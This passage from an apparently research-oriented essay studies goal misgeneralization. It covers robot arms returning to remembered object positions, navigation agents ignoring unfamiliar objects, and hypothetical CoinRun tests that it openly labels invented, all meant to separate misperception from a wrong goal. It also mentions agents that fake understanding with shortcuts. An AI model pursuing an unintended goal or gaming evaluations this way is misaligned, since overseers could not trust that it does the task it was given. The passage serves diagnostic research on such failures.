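If this diagnosis is right, one should be able to improve $\pi_{0.5}$ without any training. The model produces its movements a fraction of a second at a time. It starts from random numbers and changes them step by step, following a predicted velocity $v$, until they form a movement. Zhang and colleagues compute this velocity three times: normally, with the object names hidden from the main camera's image tokens, and with the direct pathway closed. The differences measure what each pathway contributes:

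$$v_g = v - v_{\text{grounding closed}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct closed}}.$$

They then replace $v$ by

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5 v_g - v_d,$$

which amplifies the effect of the grounding pathway and removes that of the direct one. Nobody tells the arm where the object is.

In the Object suite with moved objects, this raised the share of runs with a reach from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share of completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Performance in the ordinary LIBERO tests fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen the factor of 5 partly on tasks from the same suite. But in runs whose tasks and starting states had not been used to choose it, the share with a reach still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

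An older method amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, so it strengthens the shortcut as well as the grounding. It raised the rate at which the arm reached the target to only 26.6%. For the alphabet soup, the number of times the arm reached it fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The arm mostly closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

The correction works only when the object's name directs the model's attention to the object. In $\pi_0$, where this attention is weak, the correction raised the number of reaches from 0 to 6 in 500 runs. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the barbecue sauce is the exception. Its name draws no more attention to it than another object's name does, and the correction produced no reaches in 50 runs. The model seems unable to locate the sauce, although it locates other objects well.

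Success also depended on how far the target had moved. In a separate test on three objects from another suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. The correction raised that 24% to 50%. Even $\pi_0$ reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved least, although its name attention doesn't follow them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an arm heading for the old place can use what it sees near the gripper to adjust its path at the end. If so, only large shifts test whether an arm can find an object by name.

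### Is a remembered place a goal?

Most of these arms misgeneralize their goal under the behavioural definition used by Langosco's team. They move capably and consistently, and they act as if the aim were to grasp whatever is at the object's training position. Shah's team also requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. $\pi_{0.5}$ meets this requirement for at least some objects. It never reached the moved chocolate pudding without the correction. With the correction, and no change to its weights, it reached the pudding in 24 of 50 runs and completed the task in 20. Nobody has shown anything similar for $\pi_0$.

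Neither definition settles whether the arm's goal is to reach the place or whether it uses the place to find the object. A person who opens the old cutlery drawer after someone has rearranged the kitchen still wants a fork, but she has an outdated belief about where the forks are. The instruction shortcut is similar in one respect, since the place changes with the object that the instruction names. If the arm is using the place to find the object, then $\pi_{0.5}$ has two sources of information about where the butter is, memory and the image, and memory usually has more influence.

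The comparison fits the scene shortcut less well. OpenVLA-OFT goes to the same spot whether the instruction names the soup, the butter or nothing at all, so the spot can't be its best estimate of where the requested object is. Going there could be a habit, or it could reflect a goal unrelated to the instruction.

An arm that treats a remembered place as its destination should be able to reach it from an unusual starting position. Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose but left the target in its usual place, where an arm heading for the remembered place would still have found it. Success fell from 94.2% to 6.6% for $\pi_0$ and from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a much smaller fall for $\pi_{0.5}$, from 96.9% to 76.6%. Some arms may have reached the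 right place and then failed to grasp the target. Still, the results suggest that $\pi_0$ remembers something closer to a movement than to a place, while $\pi_{0.5}$ has a destination that it can reach in more than one way.

Whether we call the remembered place a goal or a belief, a better camera won't help $\pi_{0.5}$ much with the objects it already locates.

### Correct locations, and deliberately wrong ones

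One possible solution is to tell the arm where the object is. Tsagkas and colleagues built a model, w²VLA, that receives a map of where the object is in the camera image and a separate description of what skill to perform. Normally another network makes the map by comparing the image with the object's name. That didn't work in LIBERO because some of its objects don't look like what they are called. The "cream cheese", for instance, is a plain blue box. The researchers therefore took the correct locations from the simulator.

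With the target's correct position in its input, w²VLA completed 88.6% of the ordinary tasks but only 67.3% when Fei and colleagues' benchmark changed the layouts. However, the layout changes include extra objects as well as moved targets, and there's no separate figure for moved targets. The model also still receives the ordinary images, which could interfere with its performance.

However, success fell to 9.8% when the camera moved, which suggests a lack of skill. The map marks a position in the image, and the network has to learn which movement takes the arm there. Tsagkas and colleagues point out that what it learned holds only for the camera position used in training. It may also have learned too little about how to reach parts of the table where targets never stood during training. $\pi_{0.5}$ lost only about 11 points when the layout changed, even though it wasn't given any locations,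 but it's a far larger model with far more training.

Singh and Kanjilal also changed the training data, putting the objects and furniture in new random places in almost all of their 132,610 simulated demonstrations so that no object had a fixed place during training. They also gave their model, RageVLA, a separate part that finds the objects in the image and passes on a list of their positions. This part finds more than 99% of the objects, with a typical error below 3 mm.

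In the Object suite, RageVLA succeeded in 96.5% of runs after the objects had swapped places, while $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 19.5%. When the target was shifted by 28 cm along one side of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 10.5%.

The researchers then tested what the arm was following. They left the camera images correct but shuffled the list, so that each object was listed at another object's position. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even with everything in its original place, where a memorized movement would have worked. The policy evidently relies on the positions it is given. When the researchers removed the list instead, success in the original layouts stayed at 96.5%, so the arm can also work from the images. The failure with the shuffled list was a misperception that the researchers created by supplying false positions, which overrode the information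 in the images.

RageVLA doesn't show which change caused the improvement, since Singh and Kanjilal introduced the new data and the position list together and tested neither alone. They also trained the model only once. In the Goal suite's tests with swapped objects, it had no advantage over $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeding in 36% of them compared with a published 38%.

Varying the positions of objects in training also breaks only the link between an object and its location. Tsagkas and colleagues taught a real robot arm to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm, and varied where the objects lay. When they asked for the banana to be rotated, the model $\pi_{0.5}$ usually went to the banana but then moved it back instead of rotating it. The model had learned to find the objects in new positions, but it still tied each object to the action used with it in training.

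### Failing to find a named object in a strange house

An agent that searches an unfamiliar building has no remembered place to return to, so its failures should tell us more about recognition. Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024), in *HM3D-OVON*, tested agents in detailed scans of real homes. The agent gets the name of an object, such as "couch", and succeeds if it stops within a metre of one in at most 500 steps. The researchers sorted the failures of their best agent without a separate object detector, for three groups of names:

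| Failure | Names used in training | Close synonyms | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time, any reason | 19.5% | 25.5% | 37.3% |
| Ran out of time after ignoring the object | 2.6% | 8.6% | 16.8% |
| Came close enough, left and stopped elsewhere | 2.2% | 11.4% | 17.8% |

The agent also ran out of time without ever seeing the object in 16.8% to 20.5% of cases, and this rate varied little between the groups. The paper gives exactly the same range for stopping at the wrong object, which may be an error.

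The agent ignored objects and walked away from them several times more often as the names grew less familiar, which suggests that it didn't recognize what it had been asked to find, rather than that it lacked interest. Another result supports this explanation. The researchers added a ready-made object detector and a second policy that steers the agent straight to whatever the detector finds. Success rose from about 18% to 37% for new kinds of object, but fell slightly, from 41.3% to 38.5%, for names used in training. If the agent's problem had been getting to objects that it recognized, the second policy should have helped with familiar names too.

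Yokoyama and colleagues give no threshold for when an object counts as seen in their failure analysis. They give one only for choosing targets, which must each fill at least 5% of the camera's view from some point within a metre. An object that the agent "ignored" could therefore have filled much of its image or only a few pixels at the edge.

Some of the 2024 agent's stops at the "wrong" object were probably correct. *HM3D-OVON* counts a stop as a success only if the object's label matches the requested word, so an agent asked for a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". *StopWatch*, published in October 2026, corrected the labels and dropped the episodes with faulty ones, about a quarter of the episodes with new kinds of object. The agent's success rate then rose from 44.8% to 60.7% for familiar names and from 21.0% to 26.0% for new ones.

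The newer study also found that its own agents were good at searching but often failed to stop in the right place. When looking for new kinds of object, a policy without a separate perception model came within 0.25 m of a suitable viewpoint in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. The researchers then gave the agent accurate text before every move, listing the objects in view and the distance to the target. Success rose to 89%, and the agent never stopped in a wrong place. Most of the failures therefore came from failing to detect the target rather than from a tendency to go somewhere else.

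*StopWatch* counts a stop as correct if it is within 0.25 m of a point from which the target fills more than 5% of the image. This visibility rule is stricter, but it concerns what an agent could see from that point. An agent that walks past such a point facing the other way has come near the target without the target ever appearing in its observations.

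## Tests that separate misperception from a wrong goal

With a robot arm that takes instructions, researchers can leave the scene alone and change the request. With an agent that receives only pictures, they have to change the game. Suppose an agent has trained on CoinRun levels with a yellow coin at the right-hand end. In the test the coin is red and lies on a ledge halfway along, and the agent runs past underneath it. Its colour and its place have both changed, and either change could explain the miss. (All the counts for this agent are invented.)

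### Crossing colour with place

Moving the coin changes the game's state, while recolouring it changes only how the game draws that state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of shift. In its gridworld, starting the agent on a different side is a shift in the initial state, and sliding the agent's view by one square is a shift in observation.

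To separate the two, the experimenter tests every combination of old and new colour with old and new place. A third version of the coin provides the baseline: it is there and can be touched, but the game doesn't draw it. The same agent plays the same 20 levels in each condition and touches this many coins:

| Coin's place | Yellow | Red | Not drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 19 | 19 | 19 |
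| Ledge | 13 | 4 | 4 |

The top row gives almost no evidence about recognition, because the agent gets 19 coins at the end without seeing them. It does show that red paint doesn't disrupt the agent's running. On the ledge, the agent touches yellow coins far more often than undrawn ones, but it touches red coins no more often than undrawn ones. So the colour matters, and moving the coin is not enough on its own to make the agent ignore it.

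We still can't tell from that whether the agent misperceives the red coin or has the wrong goal. We can consider four possible agents, all of which run right by default. On the ledge, an agent should touch a coin that it doesn't detect or doesn't want only by accident, in 4 of 20 levels, or 20%. As a comparison for a coin that it detects and wants, we can suppose that another agent, trained with coins of many colours in many places, gets 16 of 20 from the same ledges, or 80%.

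| Possible agent | Defect | Yellow on ledge | Red on ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks coins, detects only yellow ones | Misperception | 80% | 20% |
| Detects all coins, seeks only yellow things | Wrong goal | 80% | 20% |
| Seeks coins, detects them only beside the end wall | Misperception | 20% | 20% |
| Detects all coins, seeks none | Wrong goal | 20% | 20% |

The original observation, a missed red coin on a ledge, is equally probable for all four. The yellow coin on the ledge separates the top two from the bottom two. With 13 coins touched and 7 missed, the likelihood ratio in favour of the top two is

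$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{13}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{7} = 4^{6} = 4096.$$

The crossed design identifies which change caused the miss. It can't show whether that change affected what the agent detects or what it pursues, because each pair contains one misperception and one wrong goal, and the ratio within each pair is 1.

In the terms of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a level with a yellow coin on a ledge distinguishes the goal "get the coin" from "run right", but not from "go to yellow things".

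The figure of 4096 is also uncertain, because an accident count of 4 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 44%. At a true rate of 40%, the ratio would be $2^{13}/3^{7}$, or less than 4. The baseline needs at least as many levels as the other conditions, and a thousand are easy to run in a simulator.

Testing one agent on more levels doesn't show whether other agents trained the same way would behave like it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold after retraining with another seed. To draw conclusions about the training procedure, an experimenter should therefore base the sample size on the number of agents, not levels. Even if ten agents trained with different seeds all show the same pattern, up to about a quarter of such agents could behave differently, at 95% confidence.

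### The coin without a rival

Perhaps the agent detects the red coin and is mildly drawn to it, but is drawn more strongly to the right. We can test this by starting the agent against the right-hand wall of a closed room, with the coin a few steps to its left, so that it cannot move any further right.

An agent in a small room will bump into things by chance, so this test also needs a coin that is present but not drawn. It needs an unfamiliar object too, such as a purple gem, in case the agent approaches anything that stands out. If the agent fetches the red coin much more often than the undrawn coin or the gem, it recognizes the coin and has some tendency to go to it, but something overrides that tendency in ordinary levels.

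Suppose our agent touches the red coin in 5 of 20 rooms and the undrawn coin in 4. The difference is too small to suggest a hidden attraction, but the result is only weak evidence against one, because the agent may never have learned to turn left for anything.

### One familiar cue at a time

The yellow paint and the tall wall beside the coin were both cues in training. To test the wall, the experimenter puts a short piece of it next to the red coin on the ledge. If the agent now touches the coin in 12 levels instead of 4, that increase alone does not show that the wall made the coin recognizable.

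However, the piece of wall also restores part of the training setting, so the agent may be heading for the wall. The control uses the same piece of wall with the coin present but not drawn. If the agent makes 11 pickups in the control, drawing the coin added only 1, and the agent was going to the wall. If it makes 4, drawing the coin added 8, and the wall must have changed how the agent responds to the coin.

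When Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter count to the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$, the number of times it was counted as reaching a moved object fell from 42 to 29, so nearly a third of the apparent successes might have been the robot returning to a familiar place.

Removing a cue can be just as informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that play the Atari game Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, and the agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle. Maps of which pixels matter highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to be watching everything they should. When the researchers held the opponent still as the ball came towards the agent, the agents did worse, even though the game should have been easier.

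Blüml and colleagues also had people play 15 altered games, to check that the changes had not simply made the games harder. People clearly improved in 13 of the 15, while the agents got much worse at most of them. The ledge needs a similar check. If people also miss coins on the ledge, the jump may be too hard.

### Raising the cost of the detour

An agent that pays to reach something must detect it and have some tendency to go there. The experimenter can therefore make the coin more and more costly to reach and see when the agent stops bothering. Take the yellow coin, since our agent ignores the red one. In the crossed design it was six steps out of the way, and the agent touched it in 13 of 20 levels. Here are two ways that the results for other distances might turn out, again with about 4 accidents in 20:

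| Possible result | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, then a sharp drop | 13 | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Steady decline | 16 | 15 | 7 | 4 |

In the first row, the agent misses the same share of coins at two steps as at eight, so the number of steps doesn't explain those misses. It may be failing to detect the coin in about a quarter of levels, perhaps because of the background. In the second row, the agent takes nearly every coin that requires few steps and leaves those that require many, so a total or occasional failure to detect the coin is a poor explanation.

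The second row doesn't rule out faint recognition, though. In the earlier model, the longest detour an agent will make is multiplied by how strongly it recognizes the coin, so an agent that recognizes the coin only faintly also gives up sooner.

The test can mislead if lengthening the route also makes the coin harder to see. A coin 16 steps away may be off the screen when the agent has to decide. The coin should stay at the same point in the picture as the route gets longer. Longer routes also contain more jumps, so the comparison agent should run every route length too.

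A limit of a few steps probably reflects the strength of a habit rather than how much reward the agent thinks the coin is worth. With a discount factor of 0.999, arriving 16 steps late reduces a reward by only 1.6%, so an agent that maximized discounted reward would take any of these detours for a coin.

### A response that needs recognition but not desire

The crossed design left two possibilities. Either the agent doesn't detect red coins, or it detects them but seeks only yellow things. To tell these apart, we need a behavior that the agent shows toward objects it isn't seeking. CoinRun agents jump over obstacles, so the experimenter makes the red coin solid and puts it in a narrow passage on the way to the right.

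An agent that detects the coin should jump before reaching it, while one that doesn't should run into it. Suppose the agent clears ordinary crates at the first attempt in 16 of 20 passages, a block that isn't drawn in 4 of 20, and the solid red coin in 12 of 20. The likelihood ratio in favour of detection is then $4^{12-8}$, or 256.

This is fairly good evidence that the red coin registers somewhere in the network and affects what the agent does, but weaker evidence that the agent recognizes it as a coin. The agent may take it for a red crate, just as some of the agents in the maze with coloured lines may have taken lines of the wrong colour for walls. An agent that wants coins but mistakes this one for a crate would also jump over it. To rule that out, we would need a response that the agent makes to coins but not to crates, and going to coins is the only such response that CoinRun gives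 it a reason to learn.

A model that handles language offers an easier second response, since one can ask it where the object is. But its answer may not depend on the same information as its movements. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studied G0.5, a robot model that produces a plan in words as well as movements. Editing the activations behind the words changed 88% of the plans but did not redirect the arm. The researchers found that the words and the movements depended mainly on different parts of the network. A robot that correctly names the butter's position may therefore lack that information in the part that moves the arm. (The evidence on redirection comes from only 35 reaching samples, and the researchers looked at the movements that the model predicted, without running them on a robot.)

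### Supplying the location

If an agent misses the coin because it can't locate the coin, giving it the coin's position should help. This is hard to do with an agent that has already been trained. A new input needs new weights, which are untrained, and an agent that has never seen an arrow on the screen hasn't learned to follow one.

Training the agent to follow the arrow first would create the behaviour that the test is supposed to look for. The agent would then go to the coin when the arrow pointed there, whatever goal it had learned before.

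The alternative is to supply locations from the start of training and see which failures remain. Blüml and colleagues compared ordinary Atari agents with agents that receive a list of objects and their properties, such as position, colour and size. Changes of colour hardly affected the agents given object lists. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in their scores, although one type of agent, built from decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Supplying the objects therefore largely removed misperception as a cause of failure. The remaining failures could come from wrong goals or from a lack of skill in the altered games, and the scores don't show which.

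Supplying the coin's location has a further problem, as the cheese channel did in the corner mazes. If the coin never moves in training, the network doesn't need to use that location.

### Decoding the location and then altering it

A researcher can also look for the coin's position inside the network, usually with a *probe*, a simple function trained to predict the position from the network's activations and then tested on new levels. If a probe finds yellow coins on the ledge but not red ones, that suggests misperception. If it finds both equally well, the result is less clear, because a probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use. Early layers hold most of the picture, so a probe there might find a red coin even in a network with random weights, which makes such a network a useful control.

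*Encoded but Not in Control* shows how far a model's behavior can diverge from the information it encodes. When the researchers changed the request given to four robot models, probes could accurately identify the requested object, but in simulation the arms went for the scene's original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13%. This doesn't show that the models knew where the requested object was, because a probe could have recovered just its name, which was in the instruction. A probe for the coin should therefore have to predict its location.

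The next step is to change the decoded location and watch the agent. Suppose the level has a second, empty ledge. The researcher alters the activations so that the probe places the coin there. If the agent now climbs to the empty ledge, it uses the location to choose its route. If its route doesn't change, it may not use the location, or the edit may have been too small or made in the wrong layer.

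It helps to work out which way the agent should move before editing its internal record. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports probes that predict the target's position from the activations of a robot model called MolmoBot, accounting for 75% of the variation in position in houses not used to fit them. The researchers edited the model's internal record of its wrist angle, but not of the target's position. For each degree they added, the wrist turned about a third of a degree in the opposite direction. Apparently the policy was correcting for a wrist that its internal record showed as turned too far.

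The paper calls this an edit to a belief rather than to an action, and notes that a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether it has found a belief or an action. Giving the agent a false position for itself could likewise make it move away from that position, while a false coin position should attract it. Someone who expected the agent always to move towards the edited position could mistake a successful edit for a failed one. Blocking a pathway, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't require finding the location first, but it can't show which location the pathway carries.

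### What brief retraining shows

Another approach is to train the agent a little more and see how quickly it learns to fetch the red coin. Shah and colleagues use this speed, compared with learning from scratch, to decide whether a model is *capable* of a task. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. A model misgeneralizes its goal when three things hold in the test setting:

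- It is capable of what the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour isn't consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The test sets no threshold for how quickly an agent must learn the intended task to count as capable. Suppose a new agent needs 40 million steps to learn to fetch red coins from ledges, and our trained agent needs 1 million. By any reasonable standard, our agent was capable, so its failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

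Those million steps may have revealed an ability to recognize red coins, or they may have created one. Shah and colleagues give an example where the difference is clear. A program books flights by scoring each one on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Tuning the weights on these three features can make the program choose the most expensive flight, because cost is already a feature, but not the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because that would need a feature the program lacks.

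A neural network has no such fixed list, and tuning can build a new detector. The experimenter can make this less likely by freezing the early layers and training only the last ones, which then have to work with whatever the early layers already detect. This isn't conclusive, since the last layers could combine existing responses to edges and colours into a coin detector.

A better control is to tune a second copy of the agent to fetch an object it has never seen, such as the purple gem. If the gem also takes 1 million steps, the agent learned quickly because it could already run and jump, and the result isn't evidence about coins in particular. If the gem takes 10 million, the network already had something that helped it learn to fetch the red coin. A third copy could be tuned to avoid the red coin. If that is just as quick, what the network already had was probably useful for recognizing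 the coin, whether the agent was learning to fetch it or avoid it.

Even a large head start doesn't show that the original agent recognized the coin it passed. The red coin may have the same outline as the yellow one, and the network may have needed only a few corrections to respond to the outline without the colour. In that case, the agent didn't recognize the red coin before tuning, yet it still counts as capable by Shah and colleagues' criterion. That criterion is more useful for measuring how far the agent is from doing the right thing than for explaining why it did the wrong one.

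### Inferring separate abilities from many tasks

Each of the tests so far isolates one possible cause. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, instead vary many things at once and use statistics to separate their effects. They do this with a *measurement layout*, a model of how an agent's abilities combine with a task's demands to produce success or failure.

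They applied it to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents search a three-dimensional arena for a reward. For each of 69 tasks they recorded how far away the reward was ($D$), how small it was ($S$), whether it lay behind the agent ($B$, from 0 in front to 1 behind) and whether it was to the left or right ($X$, −1 or 1, with 0 for the centre). Each agent has a navigation ability $N$, a visual ability $V$ and a left–right bias $b$. The layout then gives

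$$P_{\text{nav}} = \sigma\!\left(N - D\left(1 + \tfrac{B}{2}\right) + bX\right), \qquad P_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(V - S),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability of success is

$$P = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{nav}}\,P_{\text{vis}} + \lambda\nu,$$

where $\lambda$ is the agent's level of noise and $\nu$ is a constant. The two performances are multiplied because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward, and the reverse.

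The missed coin was ambiguous because the outcome depended on a product of two unknowns. The layout can separate them because each has its own kind of difficulty. An agent with poor vision fails on small rewards even when they are close, while one that navigates poorly fails on distant rewards even when they are large. The software searches for the abilities that best explain an agent's successes and failures, and reports how uncertain each estimate is.

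Two agents with similar scores came out very differently:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 |

On these estimates, cocel sees better and ocorcoll-AI navigates better. But the uncertainties (one standard deviation) are large. The agents differ by about 1.5 standard deviations in navigation and 1.3 in vision, so the results from these 69 tasks suggest that the agents have opposite weaknesses but don't establish it.

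Because nobody knew the true abilities of these agents, Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second study. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer them from results on tasks with hidden rewards. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated an understanding of hidden objects with tricks such as going to where the reward was last seen. This is a concern here because an agent that returns to the training place behaves in a similar way.

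The layout also has no term for pursuing the reward, because every entrant was supposed to pursue it. If we applied it to our coin agent, not pursuing the coin would be counted as poor vision, poor navigation, noise or a bias to the right. To use it here, we would add a term for the tendency to go to coins and vary the coin's size, colour and surroundings along with the detour. We would also include levels where the same jumps lead to the end of the level, which the agent does pursue. Those levels would measure its navigation separately, so that we didn't mistake not pursuing a coin for being unable to reach it.

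Adding terms has its own risk, because a layout can attribute failures only to the terms it contains. One of the 30 invented agents understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so it led to the wrong conclusion that the agent lacked the ability in general.

### Which results support which reading

In the table, "fetches" and "jumps" mean more often than with an undrawn coin in the same levels. Our agent fits the second row.

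| Pattern of results | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Fetches yellow coins from ledges but not red ones; doesn't jump a solid red coin; probes find yellow coins but not red ones | Misperception caused by the colour. Whether the agent would seek a red coin that it recognized is untested. |
| Fetches yellow coins from ledges but not red ones; jumps a solid red coin | Undecided: the agent may seek yellow things, or take the red coin for an obstacle. |
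| Fetches neither colour from ledges; jumps solid coins of both colours; ignores coins even in a closed room | Wrong goal, unless the agent takes every coin away from the end wall for an obstacle. |
| Fetches neither colour from ledges; doesn't jump solid coins; starts to fetch them when a piece of wall is added, but doesn't go to the wall alone | Misperception caused by the missing surroundings. |
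| Fetches coins when they are cheap to reach or have no rival, and passes them otherwise, with the same view of the coin | Mixed: the agent recognizes coins and is drawn to them, but something stronger often overrides this. Recognition may also be faint. |
| Probes find the coin; altering the decoded location redirects the agent to the new place | The agent recognizes the coin and uses its location. Any remaining misses have a later cause. |
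| Probes find the coin; altering the decoded location changes nothing | Undecided: the location may be unused, or the edit may have missed the part of the network that uses it. |
| Learns to fetch red coins quickly, and an unfamiliar gem just as quickly | Undecided: general skill explains the speed. |
| Touches coins of every colour at the end of the level, with no tests elsewhere | Undecided: running right is enough. |
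| Agents with different seeds show different patterns | No single reading for the training procedure; each agent needs its own diagnosis. |
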